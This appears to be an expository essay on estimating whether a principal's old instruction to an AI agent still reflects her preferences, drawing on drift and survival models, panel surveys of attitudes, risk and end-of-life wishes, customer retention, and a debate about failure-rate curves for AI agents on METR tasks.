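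People often confuse noise with change. In *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, Fang and Piray (2026) asked 2,532 people to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden, moving bird while wind blew the bags off course. On average, people correctly adjusted their guesses more when the bird moved more and less when the wind was stronger. But 349 people consistently treated wind as movement, and 315 consistently treated movement as wind. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, the average participant also mistook noise for change and learned faster when noise rose. An agent that makes this mistake will discard good information about a principal with stable preferences every time she gives an odd answer.

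### When the preference leaves a tolerated band

The agent can get a survival curve from drift by asking when the preferred share first moves too far from 10%. Suppose at first that only a fall matters, and the agent needs to know whether the principal has ever wanted to give less than 8%. She starts c = 2 points above this boundary.

By symmetry, half of the random walks that have touched the boundary by time t are now below it and half are above it. The chance of having touched it is therefore twice the chance of being below it now. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the chance of never having touched it is

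S(t) = 2Φ(c ÷ (σ√t)) − 1

For large t this is close to 0.8c/(σ√t), so the tail falls as t^(−1/2) even though the volatility is known. Something that has lasted a long time therefore has a median remaining life of three times its age. Ord credits this explanation of the Lindy effect to Nassim Taleb, who named a chapter after it, *Lindy as a Distance from an Absorbing Barrier* (2024).

But a principal who has gone this long without touching 8% has usually moved a long way from 10%. With σ = 1, 31% of principals never touch 8% in 25 years. A random walk is equally likely to move up or down, so the average distance above 8% is still two points if everyone who has touched 8% counts as zero. The 31% who never touched it must therefore be 2/0.31, or about 6.4 points, above 8% on average, which means they would now like to give an average of more than 14% of their income. So after a long time without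 touching 8%, it is safer to read the instruction as "at least 8%" but less accurate to read it as "exactly 10%".

Now suppose the agent minds a move of more than two points in either direction. The preferred share has to stay in a band of half-width c = 2, and wandering far away no longer protects it. Consider the density of positions among principals who have never left the band. Random movement changes this density at a rate of σ²/2 times its second derivative, and it is zero at the edges because anyone who reaches an edge drops out. The curve cos(πx/(2c)) is zero at both edges, and its second derivative is −π²/(4c²) times the curve itself. It therefore keeps its shape while shrinking at the rate

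π²σ² ÷ (8c²)

All other shapes decay faster, so the distribution of survivors eventually takes this shape, and the probability of survival then falls exponentially. *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate* (Aalen and Gjessing, 2001) gives the same rate for a walk between a reflecting barrier and an absorbing one, which is equivalent to this band folded in half at its centre.

With σ² = 1 and c = 2, the rate is 0.31 a year. Doubling the width of the band would cut the rate to a quarter, so an agent that can tolerate somewhat larger errors can rely on an old instruction for much longer.

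The rate of leaving the band rises at first and then levels off. A confirmation puts the principal back at the centre of the band, and the preference needs time to travel two points, so the chance of leaving in the next three months is only about 1 in 8,000. The chance is 9% in the first year, 25% in the second for those still inside, and about 26% a year after that. If preferences instead switch at a constant rate, a confirmation doesn't change that rate. Aalen and Gjessing show more generally that the rate of leaving rises when a process starts far from its boundary and mostly falls when it starts close by. A preference that was already borderline when the principal left is therefore at greatest risk early in the absence.

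If the agent doesn't know σ², it doesn't know the eventual rate of leaving either. Averaging over the possible values of σ² restores the heavy tail, as it did for switches. The table uses a = 2 and b = 1 for the unknown speed.

| Years since last confirmation | Never below 8%, σ² = 1 | Always from 8% to 12%, σ² = 1 | Always from 8% to 12%, σ² unknown with mean 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 91% | 91% |
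| 5 | 63% | 27% | 48% |
| 10 | 47% | 6% | 25% |
| 20 | 35% | 0.3% | 9% |
| 50 | 22% | 0.00003% | 0.9% |

The tail in the last column is heavy but not a power law. It falls roughly like exp(−1.1√t), as in Touchette and Beck's example of a density that vanishes very quickly near zero. The inverse-gamma prior puts substantial probability on very fast drift but almost none on very slow drift, with only a 1 in 2,000 chance here that σ² is below 0.1. An agent that thinks some people's preferences barely change should choose a different prior. For example, if the density of σ² were positive at zero, the tail would fall like 1/t.

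A long, steady record again justifies more trust. After ten yearly readings that each moved by only 0.2 points, the chance that the principal stays inside the band throughout a five-year absence rises from 48% to 90%, if the readings were accurate.

### Trends and settled levels

Some preferences drift in one direction. The principal's attachment to the hospital might fade steadily as she forgets the people who worked there. Aalen and Gjessing allow each individual a steady trend, drawn from a normal distribution. If the trend has a standard deviation of τ points a year and an average of zero, the variance of the forecast becomes

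σ²t + τ²t²

With σ = 1 and τ = 0.2, random movement produces a variance of 5 after five years, and the possible trend adds only 1. The two contribute equally after 25 years, and the trend contributes twice as much as the random movement after 50.

Other preferences return to a usual level. The principal might feel more generous after good news and less generous after a large bill, but keep coming back to about 10%. The standard model is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a pull that strengthens with distance. If the pull closes the gap at a rate of κ a year, the variance V gains σ² a year from random movement and loses 2κV to the pull. Starting from an exact reading, it is

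V(t) = σ²(1 − exp(−2κt)) ÷ (2κ)

This variance levels off at σ²/(2κ). With σ² = 1 and κ = 0.5, the standard deviation never exceeds one point. After fifty years, the chance that the principal's preferred share is within two points of her settled level is 95%, compared with 22% for a random walk that started there. If σ² is unknown, the forecast is still a Student t, but its width also levels off.

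The best guess also changes. Suppose the principal usually wants to give 10% but said 13% just before she left. In this model, her expected share five years later is 10 + 3 × exp(−2.5), or about 10.2%. The agent should therefore follow her long-run average rather than her latest answer, and it needs a long record to estimate that average.

Even a preference that is pulled back toward a settled level eventually strays outside any band around it. Erich and Pennell (2014), in *Ornstein–Uhlenbeck threshold regression*, use this process to model patients' health, with death or relapse occurring when health first reaches its resting level. The rate of such events levels off at a constant, and so does the rate at which a preference first leaves a band around its settled level. In the example, the eventual rate is about 0.12 a year, so a principal who is away for fifty years has almost certainly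 wanted to give less than 8% or more than 12% at some point. Yet there is a 95% chance that the share she wants to give on the day the gift is due is between 8% and 12%. For a preference like this, the survival curve badly understates how far the agent can trust the old instruction.

A strong pull toward 10% is hard to tell from noise. If the principal's enthusiasms last only a few weeks, her yearly answers will scatter around 10% just as they would if she misreported a fixed preference. In both cases, answers one year apart differ about as much as answers ten years apart. Asking her twice within a few days could separate the two, because only a real enthusiasm would show up in both answers. For an absence of several years the distinction hardly matters, since the agent should expect her to want about 10% either way.

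## What repeated surveys show about how fast preferences change

The most useful data for an agent choosing a spread of rates come from panel surveys, which ask the same people the same question several times. Panels have covered social attitudes, willingness to take risks and wishes about medical care. They show how often people change their minds about things that matter to them, though none of these topics is quite like an instruction to give money to a hospital.

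Someone may give a different answer the second time for three reasons. The answer may contain noise, because she misread the question or ticked the wrong box. Her view may have shifted temporarily, perhaps after she read a news story. Or she may have changed her mind for good. Only lasting change makes an old answer steadily less reliable over time.

### Lasting change in attitudes

Researchers can't separate these causes with only two answers, but a third helps. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) examines 183 questions from the US General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of adults three times each, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014.

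One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it all three times, 257 (11%) changed their answer between the first and second interviews. Taken at face value, this gives a rate of change of 0.06 a year and a half-life of about 11 years.

Suppose that nobody's view ever changes, and that each person says yes with some fixed probability p. The two ways to change answers and then keep the new one are yes-no-no, with probability p(1−p)², and no-yes-yes, with probability p²(1−p). These add up to p(1−p), as do the probabilities of the two ways to change and then go back, yes-no-yes and no-yes-no. So half of those who change should keep their new answer, however noisy the answers are. If instead everyone switched at the same constant rate and answered accurately, 89% should keep it, or about 228 of the 257.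 The actual number was 147, which is much closer to half.

The 147 exceed half by about 18 people, so Kiley and Vaisey conclude that less than 1% of the sample showed lasting change. This is probably an underestimate. If 37 people changed for good and the other 220 split evenly, 37 + 110 = 147 would keep the new answer. The better estimate is therefore 37 people, or 1.6% of the sample in two years, though given chance variation the true number could be anywhere from about 6 to 68. At 1.6% in two years, the rate of lasting change is about 0.008 a year, a seventh of the face-value rate, and the half-life is more than eighty years.

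If people switch between yes and no at a constant rate, estimated from their first two answers, 46% would contradict their original answer after twenty years. If answers are noisy and lasting change is rare, 21% would, and about half as many would already do so after a few days.

To compare all 183 questions, Kiley and Vaisey predict each person's third answer from the first two:

expected third answer = c + b × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

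Here c is a constant, b measures how well the two earlier answers predict the third, and φ is the weight on the more recent of those earlier answers. If people have settled views and answer with some noise, both earlier answers are equally informative and φ is 0.5. If changes last, the second answer reflects whatever still holds from the first, and φ moves towards 1. Most of the estimates fell between 0.5 and 0.6, and there was no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the questions.

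For most of these questions, an answer from four years ago predicts a person's current view about as well as one from two years ago. An agent with several old answers should average them, as it would for a preference that drifts around a usual level.

Noise pushes φ towards 0.5, and the method can't distinguish someone who really changes her mind between every pair of interviews from someone who answers at random. If the whole population moves in one direction, the shift changes the constant c but not φ.

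Some questions did show more lasting change. They included all six about gay rights, asked during years when leading politicians were changing their positions, and several about behaviour that other people can see or that leaves something behind, such as attending church or owning a gun. Confidence in the leadership of the federal executive branch had the highest φ of all, but mainly in the 2008 to 2012 panel, where the president changed between the first two interviews and people were then judging a different government. The principal's instruction has the same weakness, since new managers could change the hospital while her values stayed the same. Events like these also affect many people at once, so an agent with many principals can't treat their changes of mind as independent.

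In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) test the same 183 questions again. They describe these as more than 500 questions because they count most of them once for each of the three panels. The new method fits all three answers at once instead of only predicting the third. Settled views fitted better in 71% of the 536 cases, lasting change fitted better in 16%, and the rest were unclear. Lasting change fitted better in every panel for only three questions, which were about reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home.

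This method can't estimate what share of people changed. A good fit for settled views over four years also doesn't mean that the views will never change. At a rate of 0.008 a year, only 3% of people would change for good in four years, which could easily go unnoticed in a sample of about a thousand, but a third would change in fifty years.

### Longer panels

Four years may be too short. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used 428 measures from six long-running panels in five countries and found small but lasting changes, along with large fluctuations from year to year. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, summarises Lersch's detailed results. The best model for 297 of the measures gave each person their own straight-line trend over the years, while the best model for 112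 had no lasting change. On average, people moved by 0.07 standard deviations in ten years.

An average change of 0.07 standard deviations could mean that everyone changed slightly, or that 7% of people changed by a full standard deviation and the rest didn't change. In the first case, almost any old instruction would still be roughly right. In the second, most would be exactly right and a few would be badly wrong. The second case also implies a rate of 0.007 a year, which is close to the figure for the abortion question.

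Lersch attributes the changes to transitions in adult life, such as taking on new social roles, but Edelmann and colleagues point out that he did not measure those triggers directly. The results therefore suggest that an agent should worry more that a person's preferences have changed after a marriage or a bereavement, but not how much more.

Edelmann and colleagues then measured how much lasting change contributes to the variation in people's answers. They fitted straight lines to the answers to 609 questions from seven surveys. Stable differences between people typically account for 55% to 70% of the variation, the slopes of the lines for 3% to 8%, and scatter around the lines for 22% to 37%. The scatter includes both noise and temporary departures, which the method doesn't separate.

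A straight line describes a sudden switch in preference poorly. It captures three quarters of the variation from a single switch halfway through a survey, but only about a quarter if the switch comes a tenth of the way through. The rest counts as scatter, so the estimate of 3% to 8% is probably too low if people tend to switch rather than drift.

When the researchers dropped each person's last interview, the share due to lasting change usually fell, as it should if such change builds up over time. The share varied a lot between questions, and was high for confidence in particular leaders and for life satisfaction but very low for religious identity and views on gender roles. For more than 80% of the US questions, it was lower among college graduates than among other people, though usually by less than two percentage points.

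More frequent interviews could separate lasting change from scatter. In the lecture slides *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, Vaisey (2023) proposes a rule for a panel with up to 17 interviews. A person has really changed if her answers cross the midpoint of the scale once and never cross back, and is vacillating if they cross more than once. Under this rule, someone whose only crossing is at the last interview counts as having really changed, because the survey ends before she can cross back.

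### Willingness to take risks

An agent that invests the principal's savings needs to know how much risk she will accept. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues combined 358 measures of attitudes to risk from 33 panels with 579,114 respondents. Propensity measures record how willing people say they are to take risks. Frequency measures record how often people say they do risky things such as smoking or gambling. Behavioural measures record what people do when they choose between lotteries or play a game with money at stake.

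For each measure, the researchers calculated the correlation between the same people's results at two dates up to twenty years apart. They then fitted a curve with three parameters:

r(t) = rel × (change × (sᵗ − 1) + 1)

Here r(t) is the correlation after t years. The reliability, rel, is the share of the differences between people that does not come from random error. The second parameter, change, is the proportion of those reliable differences that is open to change. The third, s, is the stability of that changeable part from one year to the next. Rearranging the terms gives

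r(t) = rel × [(1 − change) + change × sᵗ]

The expression in square brackets has the same form as the survival curve with an immovable share: a constant part plus a part that fades exponentially. If, for illustration, rel is 0.6, change is 0.5 and s is 0.8, the correlation is 0.60 for two answers given almost together, 0.40 after five years and 0.30 after twenty, and it never falls below 0.30. An agent that read the 0.40 as "40% of people haven't changed" would be badly wrong, because most of the gap between 0.40 and 1 was there before any time had passed.

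The part of the correlation that never fades is the share of the differences between people that lasts, not the share of people who never change. For example, everyone might change but keep half of what originally set them apart from others. Drift with a pull gives exactly this curve when each person has a different usual level. Correlations also don't measure changes that everyone shares, so r(t) would stay the same if the whole population became equally more cautious after a financial crash.

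The average reliability was 0.61 for propensity measures, 0.60 for frequency measures and 0.25 for behavioural ones, so three quarters of the variation in a typical behavioural measure is noise. If the errors are independent, an agent would have to average about five behavioural measures to match the reliability of one propensity measure. Even then, the average might measure something different, because the correlations between different kinds of measure were only about 0.1 or less. A principal who calls herself cautious may not choose cautiously, and the agent has to decide whether it should follow her description of herself or her choices.

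Reliability also varies within each kind of measure. Among frequency measures, it ranged from 0.18 for ethical risks to 0.91 for smoking. Across all the correlations, the subject of the question explained 13.5% of the variation and the time between answers explained 6.8%. An agent should therefore use different spreads for different subjects before adjusting for the exact length of an absence.

For propensity measures, stability was highest in middle age and lower among the young and the old. Behavioural measures showed no clear pattern with age. The lower stability in later life counts against the idea that preferences simply settle with time, since older people have had longer to settle. Retirement or failing health may unsettle views that had lasted for decades. If so, an agent would be wrong to assume that a long-unchanged preference is certain to last.

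### Wishes about care at the end of life

Doctors face the same problem as the agent when a patient can no longer speak and has left an advance directive, a document stating what treatment she would want. Studies of whether such wishes last seem to contradict each other.

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of 5,711 patients. In 10 of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Earlier reviews had found wishes to be mostly stable, but Murali and colleagues attribute this to the reviews' reliance on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart.

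Among the 15 good-quality studies, the share of patients whose preferences changed was 7 percentage points higher for each extra assessment. The length of follow-up made no detectable difference. Lasting change should produce the opposite pattern, because it takes time to happen and would show up at the final assessment however many came before it.

Noise alone could produce a result like this. Suppose every patient has a fixed wish to accept or refuse one treatment, but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The chance that a patient's n answers are not all the same is 1 − 0.9ⁿ − 0.1ⁿ. This is 18% for two assessments, 27% for three and 52% for seven, the largest number in any of the studies. The share of patients who seem to change rises by an average of about 7 points per additional assessment.

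The changes weren't necessarily errors. Murali and colleagues mention a study that asked terminally ill patients about their will to live every 12 hours and found that it moved with their health and emotions. Several studies in the review also linked changes to depression, distress or a poor understanding of the illness. These look like real but temporary changes. Lasting change is also possible, because the estimate for length of follow-up is compatible with an extra 8% of patients changing their preferences each year.

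A Dutch study seems to show the opposite. *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018) followed 5,726 people with advance directives for six years, with a questionnaire every 18 months. Among those who had been through a life event, such as an illness or a death in the family, since the last questionnaire, only 0.4% to 1.6% said their preferences had changed. Another 1% to 2% were unsure.

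The two findings differ partly because the Dutch researchers asked people whether their preferences had changed, rather than comparing old answers with new ones. People might not notice a slow shift in their wishes, or might not mention a change they had since reversed. The respondents had also written a directive and belonged to one of the two associations that supply them, so they had probably thought about the subject more than most patients. The researchers asked about changed preferences only when someone reported a life event, so they missed anyone whose preferences changed without one.

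People's edits to their directives suggest that preferences changed more often than people reported. In one of the two associations, 6% to 10% of the members who had experienced a life event altered their directive or wrote a new one in each 18-month period. Some of these edits may have clarified an unchanged wish, but they were at least four times as common as reported changes of preference. An agent that relied on the principal to announce a change might therefore miss several revisions.

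An agent deciding whether to follow an old medical instruction needs to know more than whether a change in preference is temporary or lasting. If the principal wants to refuse treatment on most days but would accept it when frightened, the average of her past answers predicts her settled wish well but not what she would say in an emergency. The agent can't determine from the data which of these it ought to respect.

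### From survey results to rates

According to *Stability and Change in New Zealanders' Political Party Support*, only 18% of respondents in a Swiss panel reported voting for the same party in every wave from 1999 to 2007. In a German panel, about 24% stayed committed to one party in every wave from 1984 to 2001.

The table shows these and earlier results as constant rates so they can be compared with the 0.2 a year assumed for the principal.

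| Group | What counts as a change | Share changing | Implied rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, abortion question | A different answer two years later | 11% | 0.06 |
| US adults, abortion question | An estimated lasting change within two years | 1.6% | 0.008 |
| Dutch directive holders | Saying that preferences changed in 18 months | 0.4% to 1.6% | 0.003 to 0.011 |
| Dutch directive holders | Altering or adding a directive in 18 months | 6% to 10% | 0.04 to 0.07 |
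| Swiss voters | Any break in voting for one party, 1999 to 2007 | 82% | 0.21 |
| German party supporters | Any break in commitment, 1984 to 2001 | 76% | 0.08 |

The rates differ by a factor of about 80, largely because the studies count different things. The voters' rates count every temporary departure as a change. If a German voter always returned to the same party but had an 8% chance of giving a different answer in any one year, she would have only a 22% chance of giving the same answer in all 18 yearly interviews. So the German figure would be possible even if nobody had permanently changed their preference.

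An agent that knows little about an attitude can also use the 183 US questions to build a distribution of possible rates of change. Kiley and Vaisey estimate that over two years, fewer than 1% of people made a lasting change on most questions, more than 2% on perhaps a fifth, and more than 5% on none. Their method probably counts only about half of lasting changes, as it did for the abortion question. Doubling their estimates to correct for this gives yearly rates below 0.01 for most questions, above 0.02 for perhaps a fifth, and above 0.05 for none.

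A gamma spread with α = 1 and β = 80 years matches these figures quite well. Its mean is 0.0125 a year, with 20% of questions above 0.02 and 2% above 0.05. Under this spread, the chance that an attitude has not lastingly changed is 94% after five years and 62% after fifty, compared with 50% and 9% for the principal's instruction.

This spread describes differences between questions. Each question's rate is an average over everyone who answered, so it doesn't show how much people differ. If most people never change their view on some question and a few change it often, the true spread has more weight near zero than this one, and the survival curve has a heavier tail. The rates may also be too low for an instruction that costs the principal money. Repeating an opinion to an interviewer costs nothing, but a principal who gives away a tenth of her income has a reason to reconsider whenever her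 income falls.

### How long people have held a preference

Testing whether long-held preferences are safer would require comparing the chance of change among preferences held for one year, five years, twenty years and so on. None of these studies of attitudes, risk, medical wishes or party support makes that comparison. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, reviewed 52 articles and found that most of the research measures changes in wishes about particular treatments. They add that current evidence does not show how often people should review a recorded wish.

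The main obstacle is that a panel survey begins partway through people's lives. An opinion recorded at the first interview may be forty years old or may have formed that morning, and three interviews over four years provide little evidence of which is true.

A person's age is a poor substitute for how long they have held a preference. Kiley and Vaisey found consistent age differences in 22 of the 108 questions with any evidence of lasting change. Younger people changed more on 14 of them, and for political ideology all the evidence of lasting change came from people aged 30 or under. Older people changed more on the other eight, which included whether ageing parents should live with their children. Perhaps they had only recently had to think about the subject, so their opinions were new.

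The abortion question allows one crude comparison between new answers and longer-held ones. Of the 257 people who had just adopted a new answer, 43% dropped it by the next interview. Among all respondents, most of whom had presumably held their first answer for longer, 11% changed between the first two interviews. New answers therefore seem about four times as likely to change.

But noise produces the same pattern, even in a population whose views never change. Suppose everyone in that population gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Among people whose latest answer differs from the one before, 50% will give a different answer next time. The figure is 11% for people whose last two answers match and 10% for those whose last three match. A researcher who sorted people by how long their answers had stayed the same would find that older preferences seem less likely to change, even though none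 had ever changed. To avoid this, a survey would have to measure the noise separately, for example by repeating the question within a few days.

Businesses have cleaner records because a company knows the day each subscription began and ended. It can therefore measure the chance of leaving by length of stay without relying on anyone's memory. Fader, Hardie and colleagues (2018) report in *"How to Project Customer Retention" Revisited* that, among customers who joined at the same time, the share who stay from one period to the next typically rises over time. This is the closest evidence to what the agent needs, and it shows the expected pattern.

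The standard explanation is the averaging effect in discrete steps. In the beta-geometric model, each customer has a fixed chance of leaving at every renewal, and that chance varies between customers according to a beta distribution with parameters a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b). Each renewal adds 1 to b, just as each unchanged year adds 1 to the β of a gamma distribution. Among customers who have renewed n times, the average chance of leaving at the next renewal is therefore

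a ÷ (a + b + n)

With a = 1 and b = 4, the chance that a remaining customer leaves is 20% at the first renewal, 10% after five renewals and 6.7% after ten, even though no customer has become more loyal. Fader and colleagues extend the model so that a customer's own chance of leaving can also change over time.

Retention is still an imperfect guide to preference. A customer may leave because the price went up or she moved house, while still liking the product. She may also stay for years after she has stopped wanting it, because cancelling is a nuisance or she has forgotten she is paying. The principal's yearly gift could similarly continue after she had stopped wanting to give it, if her bank sent it automatically.

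## Testing whether each preference changes at a constant rate

Long-standing customers may be less likely to leave because each one becomes more loyal with time. This is *hardening*, a fall in a preference's own rate of change as it ages. In the beta-geometric model, the pattern comes instead from *variety*, which means that each customer's chance of leaving stays constant but differs from other customers' chances.

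Fader and colleagues tested variety among customers using thirteen years of subscription records, scaled to 1,000 customers who joined together. About 37% left at the first renewal, but only 5% of those remaining left at the twelfth. Fader and colleagues fitted the beta-geometric model to the first eight years. The fitted model predicts that 170 customers would remain in the thirteenth year, and the actual number was 173.

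This is a good forecast, but it doesn't rule out hardening, because a thousand identical customers who all became more loyal at the right pace would produce the same numbers.

The model fit the company's high-end customers less well. About 13.1% of them left at the first renewal and 14.5% of the rest at the second. If each customer's chance of leaving is constant, the group's rate shouldn't rise. The rise could be random variation in a sample of 1,000, but other companies have seen the same early dip in retention. Fitted to the first five years, the model also predicted too few remaining customers in the thirteenth year, 307 when there were 394. With their extended model, Fader and colleagues concluded that when a customer's own chance of leaving isn't constant, it is more likely to rise than to fall, even where the group's retention improves every year.

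### Rising rates with a falling average

A group's average rate can fall while every member's rate rises, if the members differ enough. Gurland and Sethuraman (1994) give extreme examples in *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates*. In one, 70% of the units wear out, with a failure rate that grows as the square root of age, and the other 30% have a low constant rate. The average rate starts to fall when about half of the units that wear out are still working. In another, 95% of the units have a failure rate that grows exponentially and 5% have a low constant rate, yet the average falls almost from the start. Gurland and Sethuraman warn that engineers who pool data to get a larger sample may see a falling failure rate in machines that are wearing out.

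The same could happen with instructions like the principal's. Suppose each instruction's rate of change is proportional to its age, so that its accumulated rate after t years is zt². Let z vary between people, with an exponential distribution whose mean is 1/25. Averaging over z works as it did for constant rates, with t² in place of t:

S(t) = 25 ÷ (25 + t²)

h(t) = 2t ÷ (25 + t²)

The effective rate rises to 0.20 a year at age five, then falls to 0.16 at ten and 0.09 at twenty, even though each instruction's own rate quadruples between ages five and twenty. Someone who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that instructions become more stable after five years.

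### A dispute about AI agents

Researchers who study AI agents have faced the same problem. The research organisation METR measures how often agents complete tasks that take humans different amounts of time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human, which would give each agent a half-life, like a radioactive atom. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, succeeded half the time at 59-minute tasks. A constant rate implies that it would succeed 80% of the time at 19-minute tasks, and METR's estimate was 15 minutes. Ord suggested that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and that failing any of them means failing the whole task.

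Human success rates fell more slowly with task length than this model implies. People succeeded about half the time at tasks of 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at tasks of twelve hours. If their failure rate were constant, they would have succeeded at only 0.4% of the twelve-hour tasks. Ord mentioned that this might come from combining people of different ability, and added in a footnote that differences between tasks could have the same effect on the curves for AI agents.

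In February 2026 Ord changed his mind after seeing a new analysis that fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. A Weibull curve has the form

S(t) = exp(−(t/τ)^κ)

where τ sets the time scale and κ is the *shape*. The rate of failure is proportional to t^(κ−1), so it falls with time if κ is below 1, stays constant if κ is 1, and rises if κ is above 1. The fitted shape was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, and it was below 1 for every model. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, took this as evidence that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task.

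In November 2026 Zhao showed that this doesn't follow. Zhao assumes that each task's accumulated failure rate is (t/s)^k multiplied by the task's own difficulty Z, and that all tasks share the same shape k. A pooled Weibull curve with shape κ can then come from any k of κ or more, but not from a smaller k. The fitted κ of 0.6 is therefore compatible with failure rates that fall during a task (k = 0.6), stay constant (k = 1) or rise (k = 2).

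Failure rates on very short tasks show why k can be above κ but not below it. In the pooled curve, the share of failures at a short length t is about (t/τ)^κ, while a task of difficulty Z has a failure probability of about Z(t/s)^k. If k were below κ, t^k would be far larger than t^κ at very short lengths, so the individual tasks would produce more early failures than the pooled curve contains. If k is above κ, tasks of ordinary difficulty produce too few early failures, but a few extremely hard tasks can supply the rest.

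### How repeated attempts help

Two attempts at the same task share the same difficulty. If they are otherwise independent, both succeed with probability exp(−2Z(t/s)^k). Doubling t^k has the same effect as multiplying t by 2^(1/k), so this is also the chance that a single attempt would succeed if the task were 2^(1/k) times as long. Averaging over Z gives

P(both attempts succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

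The right-hand side uses only the curve for single attempts, so a researcher who has both curves can solve for k. If failure rates are constant, two successes at one hour are exactly as likely as one success at two hours. If failure rates rise during a task, a single task with the same chance of success is shorter than two hours, and if they fall, it is longer. Zhao proves that this test of whether failure rates rise or fall works even if the individual curves aren't Weibull curves.

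METR's agents attempted most tasks several times, so Zhao could apply the method. In the main analyses, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. In the older of two data releases, the estimates suggested a rising rate for each of the five strongest models. Results from the newer release were less consistent. When Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with real people, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise.

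To infer what happens within a task, Zhao must also assume that the first part of a long task is as hard as it would be on its own. Zhao tested this by giving an open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic steps. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. A second model showed a larger drop. Long tasks were harder from early on, which makes failure rates seem to rise within a task even if they don't. We therefore can't tell from METR's data whether an agent's failure rate rises or falls as a task goes on.

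### Two preferences from the same person

This last problem is less serious for preferences. An agent that watches a preference for ten years also sees the first five years, so it doesn't have to infer them from other, shorter-lived preferences. The agent needs two preferences from each of many people instead of two attempts at a task. For example, it could use a donor's first charity and the one she chose next.

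Suppose that S(t) is 5/(5 + t), so half of all preferences last five years. The share of people whose two preferences both last five years depends on the cause of the falling rate:

| Cause of the falling average rate | Both preferences last five years |
|---|---|
| Everyone is alike, and each preference hardens | 25% |
| People differ, and each preference has a constant rate | 33% |
| People differ even more, and each preference's rate rises in proportion to its age | 41% |

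The first figure is 50% of 50%, or 25%, because one person's preferences change independently of each other if everyone is alike. The second is S(10), and the third is S(7.1), since 2^(1/2) × 5 is about 7.1. If the single-preference curve is already known, the gap between 25% and 33% would equal two standard errors with about 130 people.

The comparison assumes that the two preferences end for different reasons. If a bereavement leads someone to change both her charity and her will, the two preferences will look more alike than her underlying rate would make them. Zhao shows that this correlation makes the individual shape seem too high, which could hide real hardening. Preferences held at different times are safer to compare. Noise in the records can also mislead, as it did with repeated surveys, because careless answers make some people look changeable.

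### Survival curves for stored facts

Karhade fitted Weibull curves to far more records: 11,157 facts from successive versions of 107 Wikipedia articles, and almost 400,000 facts about 1,163 simulated patients. A clustering program grouped the facts, mainly by how often someone recorded them and how much they changed. The fitted shapes ranged from 0.17 to 0.35 for the Wikipedia groups and from 0.26 to 0.64 for the patient groups, except for chemotherapy drugs, which had a shape of 1.48.

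Karhade calls this a nearly universal Lindy effect and argues that constant-rate models greatly overestimate the chance that a ten-year-old fact will be replaced. That may be right for a forecast based on age, but by Zhao's result, shapes this low are compatible with hardening, constant rates or rising rates for the individual facts. The groups were also very mixed. The largest patient group, for example, combined blood pressure with employment and medication.

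A shape above 1 is more informative, because in Zhao's model only rising individual rates can produce it. Rising rates fit chemotherapy, since a course of treatment ends, but the chemotherapy group contained only 64 facts. These facts came from a simulator, so the result may reflect little more than the treatment schedules built into it.

Karhade also tested the method on artificial data with known shapes. The last column gives the results after splitting each group by setting, such as intensive care or an outpatient clinic.

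| Kind of fact | True shape | Estimated shape | Estimates for separate settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent facts | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.68 to 0.72 |
| Periodic assessments | 0.80 | 1.03 | 1.02 to 1.15 |
| Volatile measurements | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.99 to 1.20 |
| Current state, such as treatment or job | 1.20 | 0.90 | 1.15 to 1.24 |

Karhade emphasises that the method correctly found a falling rate for permanent facts. It got the direction wrong for the other three kinds. It found a falling rate for facts whose rate was rising or constant, and a roughly constant or slightly rising rate for periodic assessments, whose rate was falling.

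The shape estimates for current-state facts were too low because they pooled settings with different typical lifetimes, about 51 days in one and 353 in another. This made the rate of change appear to fall with age. Splitting the facts by setting brought the estimates back close to 1.20. The estimates for periodic assessments were too high in every setting, so splitting didn't help. One possible reason is that Karhade's formula counts a fact's survival again each time someone confirms it, always starting from when the fact was new. This adds more apparent survival at young ages than at old ones, so the early rate looks too low and the shape too high. Since the estimates were wrong by 0.2 to 0.3 in both directions, a fitted shape of 0.9 is no evidence that anything becomes less likely to change with age.

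Karhade then used the artificial data to test whether discounting old facts helps a system find current ones. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the system ranks current facts nearer the top. A system that ignored age scored 0.274. When the system discounted every fact at the same exponential rate, the score fell to 0.015, because it ranked permanent facts at the bottom for being old. Karhade's full model, with different curves for different kinds of fact, settings and individuals, scored 0.260, which recovered nearly all of the loss but was still no better than ignoring age.

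Using one rate of change for every preference may be worse for an agent than using no rate at all. The agent should first work out which kinds of preference last, and only then consider whether each preference becomes less likely to change the longer it lasts. Fader and colleagues similarly conclude that allowing for differences between customers matters more than allowing for changes in each customer.

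### When the cause makes a difference

A single forecast based only on a preference's age is the same whether variety or hardening produced the pooled curve 5/(5 + t).

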